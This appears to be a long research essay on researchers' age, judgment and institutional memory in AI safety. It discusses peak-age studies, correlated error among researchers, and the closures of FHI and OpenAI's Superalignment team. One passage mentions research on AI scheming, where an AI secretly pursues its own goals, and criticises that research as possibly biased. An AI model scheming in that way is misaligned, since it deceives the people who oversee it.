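Planck also wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. The study used a program that groups papers by subject to define the small subfields each scientist had worked in, then compared these with similar subfields whose eminent scientists had not died.

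After a star scientist died, the number of papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7%, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The rise was greatest among the most cited papers, at about 38% for the top 1%, and there was no increase among the least cited.

The people responsible were mostly outsiders to the subfield, "though not necessarily novice scientists". Azoulay and colleagues could classify only authors on a list of American medical school faculty, so students and postdocs who did much of the work may be missing. But the study gives no reason to think that age was the important factor. The newcomers drew on different and more recent research, and they worked on the subfield's central questions without radically overturning its earlier work.

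The stars don't seem to have kept people out deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review government grant applications, and another three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous figure. Fewer outsiders also tended to enter fields where researchers mostly wrote papers with each other, or where the star's collaborators helped decide who got grants, though the evidence on these points is weaker.

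Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. But AI safety has some of the features that seemed to discourage outsiders. It is small, one philanthropic funder dominates, and employers prefer to hire people they already know. Even if many of its researchers are in their mid-twenties, a tight-knit field can lack outsiders if they all learned the subject from the same reading list.

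### Counting everyone who tried

Many arguments about young discoverers leave out how many young people were trying. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 700 are under 30, and a panel picks its 100 best papers. Although people under 30 wrote 60 of them, the older researchers wrote about 1.6 times as many per person (13.3 per 100 researchers, compared with 8.6).

The right denominator can be hard to choose. If 200 of the younger people are fellows who each work three months of the year, they amount to 50 full-time researchers. Counting them that way raises the younger group's rate to 10.9 per 100 and reduces the older group's advantage to about 1.2. Some of that advantage may come from weaker researchers leaving the field before 30, in which case the older group would do better even if nobody improved with age.

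*The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States* (Matthews, Calhoun and colleagues, 2011) found that 96 biomedical scientists who won Nobel Prizes between 1980 and 2010 had done the work at an average age of 41. They may have been slightly older than their colleagues, because they did much of this work decades before 2008, when scientists were younger. The average grant holder in 1980 was 39. The average first-time recipient of a major government grant in 2008 was 42, but comparing the laureates with that group doesn't show that the system makes people wait until their best years are over.

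Survivorship bias makes stories of young geniuses even less reliable, because people remember the successes and never hear of most failures. If 2,000 people start in a field as teenagers and 20 of them do great work, while 200 start at 30 and four do, the late starters are twice as likely to succeed. But 83% of the 24 great researchers started as teenagers, so their biographies would make an early start look nearly essential.

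AI safety has grown so fast that most of its researchers have probably been in the field for less than five years. Most of its best-known results will therefore come from people early in their safety careers, whether or not inexperience helps. Nobody can yet say when alignment researchers do their best work, because hardly any of them have had a full career.

### What kind of field is alignment?

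Fifteen years ago, when alignment research consisted of arguments and proofs, it looked something like physics in the 1920s. Little of the older literature bore directly on it, and a clever newcomer could probably read most of what mattered in a few months. Jones and Weinberg's results suggest that people in their twenties would make important contributions in such a field.

Most AI safety research is now experimental, which should favour somewhat older people, according to the same results. Newcomers need to design experiments that rule out other explanations and read a fast-growing literature. The mathematical theory of agents, the area most like early quantum mechanics, is now a small part of the field and requires a lot of mathematics.

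But experimental work in a new area can also favour the young. In physics, the shift towards youth appeared among experimenters as well as theorists, which suggests that it happened partly because older knowledge lost value. Similarly, large language models have left many methods that AI researchers spent years mastering before 2018 of little use.

Jones's patent data suggest that if the prerequisites do keep growing, alignment teams will get larger and their members more specialised, while people will still start at about the same age. A 25-year-old could then be very useful in a team whose other members have the knowledge that he or she lacks. This fits Packalen and Bhattacharya's finding about young first authors with experienced last authors, and makes the shortage of senior researchers look like a bigger problem than the number of young ones.

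Theoretical and experimental programmes may therefore need different recruitment policies. A programme in mathematical alignment has some reason to look hard for brilliant 20-year-olds, but one in control or evaluations has little reason to prefer them to capable 40-year-old engineers, except that the younger recruits are cheaper and can relocate more easily.

### The argument for funding teenagers

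In an online discussion about AI safety funding, one participant argued for giving money to teenagers. A sceptic looked up some famous discoveries and found that Newton invented calculus at 24, Einstein had his miracle year at 26, Hamilton reformulated mechanics at 28 and Cantor invented set theory at 29. The sceptic concluded that people peak between their early twenties and 30, and that 18 is usually too young.

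The advocate replied that Einstein had begun studying physics at 17 or 18, and might have discovered nothing if he had started at 26. On this view, a grant to an 18-year-old shouldn't be expected to produce results for at least four years, because it lets the teenager start learning a subject that no university would teach at that age. The advocate was also willing to fund people aged 25 to 40, but expected the most successful to have started in their field, or a very similar one, as teenagers.

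The sceptic agreed about starting early but advised young people to learn general mathematics and computer science, because those subjects offer far more high-quality material, and to do AI safety on the side. Chris Olah, the interpretability researcher without a degree, appeared to be an exception, and short timelines might also change the advice.

Both sides cited famous people, so survivorship bias affects their arguments equally. When people asked for a citation, a participant linked to *Age and scientific genius*, a 2014 review by Jones, Reedy and Weinberg. According to its abstract, great scientific output "typically peaks in middle age", but some scientists make pioneering contributions much earlier or later. This leaves room for exceptional teenagers but provides no way to identify them.

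The advocate's point about lead time is still a good one, and Jones's finding that lost early years are never made up supports it, but the Nobel data suggest that the gain is modest. Among laureates, each extra year of age at the highest degree was associated with doing the prize-winning work about 0.3 years later. If that pattern held, someone who finished training four years sooner would make their discovery a little over a year sooner. Laureates are an unusual group and the relationship may not be causal, but it doesn't suggest that a late start ruins a career.

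The sceptic's advice seems better for most teenagers, because general mathematics and programming are prerequisites for most current safety work and will still be useful if alignment or the student changes direction. The case for a grant is stronger when a teenager already knows both and has a good mentor, and the grant can then be small. Justifying the expensive residential programmes for school pupils would take much better evidence than a list of prodigies.

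### Measuring age and discovery in alignment

No published data seem to link alignment researchers' ages to the quality of their papers. AE Studio's survey and the MATS records cover age or education but not who produced the important results. Studies of other fields also measure quality in different ways, and the choice of measure can change the result. *Generational differences in international research collaboration* cites a study in which researchers' average citations fell until the age of 50, while their output of highly cited papers kept rising until retirement.

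A researcher could ask a panel to choose the best alignment papers from each year since 2018, with the authors' names removed. Panel members would recognise many of the papers, so a second list based on citations, adjusted for year, would help. The researcher would then record when each first and last author was born or earned a first degree, and when they began safety work. Analysing these dates separately would show whether a 40-year-old newcomer resembles other newcomers or other 40-year-olds.

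The denominator is harder to obtain because it requires the same dates for everyone who worked in the field that year, including those who published nothing and later left. Old versions of organisations' staff pages would supply many of the names, and fellowship programmes could supply others. Part-time workers and fellows should count in proportion to the time they worked.

The study would also need many papers. In the invented field above, where people under 30 wrote 60 of the 100 best papers, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the older group's advantage could be anything from none to 2.3 times. With 400 papers, the range would narrow to between 1.3 and 1.9 times, but a list that long would include many papers that nobody thinks are outstanding.

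## Effects of a young workforce on judgment and institutional memory

Critics of AI safety's young workforce worry about the field's judgment and its institutional memory, the knowledge of past decisions, failures and methods that an organisation or field keeps when people leave. A field can make discoveries quickly and still pick the wrong problems, or repeat work that failed five years earlier.

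### How judgment changes with age

Mental abilities peak at very different ages. Hartshorne and Germine (2015), in *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?*, analysed online tests taken by nearly 50,000 people. Processing speed peaked at about 18 or 19. Short-term memory improved until about 25 and began to decline at about 35. Vocabulary, a common measure of accumulated knowledge, kept growing into the late sixties. The median MATS fellow is 27, which is near the peak age for processing speed and about 40 years before the peak for vocabulary. The study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, so some of the differences may be due to generation rather than age.

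For some decisions, people do best in middle age. In *The Age of Reason*, Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues (2009) examined ten kinds of borrowing in which mistakes led to higher interest rates or avoidable fees. Borrowers made the fewest mistakes at about 53. This pattern may not apply to choosing research problems, because borrowers can learn from a bill every month, while someone who chooses an alignment problem may wait ten years to find out whether it was the right one.

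Experience seems to help much less where feedback is slow. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied 284 experts who made forecasts about politics and economics over many years. Their accuracy was almost unrelated to how long they had worked in their field or whether they had a doctorate. Their way of thinking mattered more, and those who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big theory. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues found that less than an hour of training, which young researchers could easily take, made forecasters 6 to 11% more accurate than untrained ones.

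These studies measured experience and training rather than age, and nobody seems to have compared the judgment of younger and older AI safety researchers. The claim that a young field has poor judgment is therefore inferred from other areas, and the forecasting research gives it little support. Experience should matter more for decisions that come up often and have visible results, such as whom to hire or when to stop a failing project.

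### Why a hundred similar judges count as three

When a field pools its researchers' opinions, independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but mistakes that come from the same reading list, mentors or funder don't, because everyone errs in the same direction.

Suppose *n* people each estimate the same quantity, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

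*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Number of people | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Nobody has measured *r*, the correlation between researchers' judgments, for AI safety, so the values used here are invented. If *r* is 0.3, a hundred people's judgments carry about as much information as three independent ones, and hiring 900 more people adds almost nothing. The equivalent number of independent judgments can never exceed 1/*r*, however large the field becomes.

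Suppose the hundred people add ten outsiders, whose errors also correlate at 0.3 with each other but not at all with the insiders' errors. If the two groups' averages get equal weight, the combined average is as accurate as that of 5.9 independent people. If each person gets equal weight, the figure is only 3.9, because the insiders dominate the average. A field can therefore recruit outsiders and still gain little if it gives their judgments little weight.

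The outsiders also need to know the subject. If their errors have twice the variance of the insiders' errors, equal weighting gives only 3.8.

Age doesn't appear in the formula. A group of 60-year-olds who all trained in one laboratory could have a higher *r* than a group of 25-year-olds from ten disciplines. Youth matters indirectly, because people who have had only one career have had fewer chances to learn another way of thinking, and because the field draws heavily on a few quantitative subjects.

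### Do views in the field cluster?

AE Studio's 2024 survey is the best evidence on this, although its sample is unrepresentative. About 55% of the alignment researchers who answered identified as at least somewhat progressive, and only four people (about 3%) identified as conservative. Berg and colleagues compare this with the political imbalance in universities and suggest that, as the field does more policy work, it could cause similar problems. Respondents also valued compassion highly and tradition little, but their views on liberty varied widely.

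The respondents' views on technical questions were less uniform than they thought. Most didn't expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that other alignment researchers did. They generally disagreed that alignment research and making AI more capable were mutually exclusive, but expected their colleagues to think they were. They also overestimated by about 2.5 times how much the community valued high intelligence over qualities such as a strong work ethic.

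Such misjudgments could make people act alike even when they privately disagree. A researcher who expects AGI in 15 years might choose a project that will produce results in two, because she thinks everyone else is in a hurry and will judge her work accordingly. The survey doesn't show how often this happens. Respondents weren't complacent, though, since they generally thought alignment research was not on track to succeed and was leaving many plausible approaches unexplored.

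None of these answers measures *r*, since people can agree because they are right. Measuring it would take forecasts from the same researchers on questions that are later clearly settled. One of the survey's questions, whether AGI will arrive within five years, should be settled by spring 2029.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that the conditions for groupthink exist in the field. Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Researchers, funders and company staff often live and socialise together in the Bay Area and London. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them.

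Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Duplicated work is a more concrete harm than groupthink, and outsiders can check for it by comparing publication dates. But the complaint comes from rivals for students and attention, and Transformer doesn't estimate how much work was duplicated.

The article also covers a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape language research of the 1970s. Some scientists then believed they had taught apes to use sign language, but critics later argued that they had read too much into the animals' behaviour. According to the paper, the scheming studies come mostly from a small, overlapping group who already expected to find dangerous AI. The paper argues that this makes bias likely, but it doesn't show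 that any particular result is wrong.

### How a field forgets

A field can lose knowledge even if it keeps all its papers. The best-known study of this is MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The two sociologists interviewed American nuclear weapons designers and concluded that much of their skill was judgment, learned by working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with test results. Such knowledge is tacit, meaning that people haven't written it down and perhaps couldn't. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a whole generation of designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons could in an important sense be "uninvented", even if the documents survived.

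Missing knowledge was one reason Britain took longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. British scientists had worked on the American project during the war, but Britain still needed nearly six years, from 1947 to 1952, to test its own bomb, compared with about three for the Americans. Britain also had less money and had to build its own plants.

AI safety researchers can publish code as well as papers, and rerunning an experiment on a small model may take an afternoon. Failed attempts and the reasons for decisions are much harder to recover.

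Suppose a fellow needs two days to write up a failed idea, and someone else would need 20 days to repeat it. Writing it up saves time overall if it has more than a one in ten chance of preventing a repeat. But someone else saves that time, and the fellow needs a result to show employers after the 12 weeks. A MATS mentor pointed out in a forum discussion that even when mentors want fellows to think carefully, a project that is easy to show off does more for the fellows' careers.

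Failures in field-building are even less likely to be published. Someone who helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020 wrote in a comment years later that their clearest effect had been on a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety. The participant soon left a job outside machine learning, joined OpenAI to make its models more capable, and was still doing that when the comment was written. The commenter thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm. Anyone planning a similar workshop in the meantime would have wanted to know about this case.

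Fast growth makes the loss of institutional memory more likely. If about half the field has under three years' experience, many newcomers learn its history from people who didn't experience it themselves.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is better documented than most organisations that have closed. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an account by one of the institute's first researchers, who warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. For *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough interviewed former staff and put questions to Oxford University, which replied with a short general statement.

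The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hired people on contracts of two or three years because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. Perhaps 30% received an offer to extend. The short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual people, but of ten researchers hired in the same year, only about three could expect to be there four years later, and about one after another renewal at the same rate. The memory of the early years therefore depended on a few people who stayed, such as Nick Bostrom, the director, and Anders Sandberg.

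In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. FHI relied on short contracts and couldn't replace people who left, so its headcount fell from a peak of about 40 to its 2017 level by June 2022. Much of a £13.3 million grant from Open Philanthropy remained unspent. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned in March 2024 that FHI was closing when a university IT worker asked for his computer back. This was a bad way to hand over unfinished work, but there seems to be no public list of what was lost.

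Much of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) survived its closure. Its *Archived Papers* lists technical reports up to the final one. The AI governance team, FHI's largest, had left in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions and continues as GovAI. Jan Leike, who worked at FHI before joining OpenAI, is now at Anthropic, and Toby Ord works on AI governance elsewhere in Oxford. The closure therefore mostly removed a place where a philosopher, a biosecurity specialist and a machine-learning researcher could spend years in the same rooms.

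The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) would be hard to rebuild. Its Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to find a direction, ended when FHI closed, and three months on a mentor's project is a poor replacement. A member of FHI told Sandberg that the institute's success depended on having the right people and culture, and that an administrator who copied its structure would be running a "cargo cult", imitating its form without what made it work. MacKenzie and Spinardi make a similar point about weapons designers. However, FHI's alumni have a reason to think their institute was special.

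Inexperience in management may have contributed to FHI's closure, but youth didn't cause it. Bostrom was in his late forties when the freeze began, and the Faculty was experienced. Sandberg admits that FHI didn't invest enough in university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. He adds that managers outside academia know the last lesson well. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the scholars programme, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership in his 2021 resignation letter but criticised his delegation and communication. The Global Priorities Institute, a philosophy institute with similar interests in the same Faculty, outlasted FHI. Ough describes it as less zany and easier for academics to understand.

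The Faculty has not publicly explained the freeze, according to Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. Without the Faculty's account, anyone setting up a similar university institute can't tell which mistake mattered most.

### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Fortune (2024) reported that it never kept the promise. According to Quartz (2024), both leaders resigned on 14 May 2024, and within days OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded the team and that its other research groups would absorb the work.

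Less than ten days later, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to make recommendations to the board (Fortune, 2024). A committee can review decisions but can't replace a group that runs experiments. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and the co-founder John Schulman, though not all of them had been on the Superalignment team.

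The team's published work remained available. Its best-known paper, from December 2023, studied whether a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Leike moved to Anthropic, and Anthropic's automated researchers were working on the same problem in April 2026. The field kept much of the team's knowledge, which moved from one company to another, but OpenAI had to rebuild. Its recent job adverts show that it again has more than one team working on alignment.

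The loss of unpublished results is only an inference, but a reasonable one, because people who leave a company can't take its internal records with them and those who stay may not know which experiments mattered. Company review also makes failures less likely to be written up for outsiders. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, legal and communications staff searched drafts for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. This is one anonymous account, and it concerns the company's rules rather than anyone's age.

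The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team were experienced, and they left a company whose priorities they no longer trusted. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI would probably have lost them even if its workforce had been older.

### Criticism of inexperienced leaders

In the post *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued that the field gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who start organisations. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, replied in the comments that encouraging young people to start AI safety organisations would by default produce companies that sell vaguely safety-related training environments to the big AI companies. He guessed this would make things worse, but said he wasn't confident.

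Habryka's reason was that the market doesn't correct mistakes in AI safety. A start-up that makes something useless runs out of customers, but a nonprofit can continue as long as its donors like it. He therefore wanted founders to have their own understanding of what the field should do, and to show it by writing in public or by working for a long time with a mentor who had. He made a similar criticism of grantmakers, saying that a lack of strategic understanding of AI had badly damaged Open Philanthropy's community-building work. Kidd replied that several of Open Philanthropy's staff and associates had produced some of the best research on the big questions about AI risk.

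Habryka was criticising people's understanding rather than their age, and a 50-year-old consultant with no knowledge of AI would fail his test too. His wider explanation of bad decisions, in *People sometimes make mistakes. (Citation Needed)*, isn't about youth either. He argues that paranoia is the main reason decision-making has got worse in many areas, and that neither intelligence nor information explains much of the decline. He thinks the problem applies to grants and fellowships, where evaluators have to guess which applicants are only trying to look good.

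Neel Nanda generally recommends getting some experience in the field before starting an organisation, because founders must constantly judge what is best without mentors and often without clear feedback. Kidd pointed out that Nanda had few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first asked him to be a mentor, yet became one of the field's most influential mentors. His case is a good example of a successful bet on a beginner, but it is little evidence of how MATS's other bets on beginners turned out.

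Habryka also claimed that the typical MATS fellow had become weaker over several cohorts, and that half of the fellows could not explain at the end of the programme why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disagreed. MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and he said that mentors' ratings and coding scores had risen. The lower acceptance rate is weak evidence that fellows improved, because the extra applicants could have been worse. A participant in both 2023 and 2025 thought that quality had fallen slightly, with fewer very weak fellows but also fewer very impressive ones. The participant also thought that most fellows were still worried about the risk from AI.

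These views could all be partly right if fellows have become better engineers who know less about the field's arguments. MATS could check this using its mentors' ratings of fellows' knowledge of AI safety. It would need to calculate each cohort's average using only mentors who took part in several cohorts, because the mix of mentors has also changed.

The clearest documented case of harm from inexperience is FHI's management, by Sandberg's own account. Nobody has compared organisations with experienced and inexperienced founders, or grants made by experienced and inexperienced grantmakers, so the claim that young leaders have steered the field badly rests on the impressions of people who have long worked in it. Those impressions deserve some weight, but only some, because senior people in most fields think standards are slipping.

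### Speed, forums and senior scientists

Young organisations can argue in their defence that they move quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Slowness can do harm, as it did at FHI, where Jan Kulveit led a Covid forecasting project. He wanted to expand it to warn about a second wave and had an offer of funding, but accepting the money through the university turned out to be too difficult.

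Speed requires few approvals, though, and a 50-year-old founder can work without them as easily as a 25-year-old. Skipping outside review is also riskiest for people who haven't learned to spot their own errors. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, listed the reasons that non-academic safety researchers gave him for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues, including that they didn't know how to write the papers.

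The field's public forums are a better source of institutional memory. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum preserve long technical arguments, often with objections in the comments, and these records outlast the organisations their writers worked for at the time. Anyone can still read Kidd's exchange with Habryka, whereas a similar argument at a university would probably have taken place in a committee meeting.

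Forums preserve only what people choose to post, and the posts help only if people read them. Kidd says MATS has tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, and that fellows have generally been less interested in them than in its seminars. One former fellow suggested that people competing for extension funding have little time for anything else. A programme could address this by giving each new fellow a short list of earlier attempts at their own problem, which is more useful than a general history.

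Senior scientists have also joined the field. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, at 75, to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio has chaired an international report on AI safety and founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer systems. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun, who has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival. Researchers with comparable records and decades of experience can therefore disagree sharply about the risk, as Tetlock's results would suggest.

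Hinton and Bengio probably help most with correlated error, since they formed their views of machine learning long before AI safety reading lists existed. They can't supply the field's institutional memory because they weren't involved in its early years. That memory depends on people leaving a record when they go. As a condition of a grant, funders could ask for a few pages on what the group tried, what failed and whom to ask about it. Sandberg's report on FHI is about 90 pages with photographs, but two days' work by a departing fellow would be enough for most projects.
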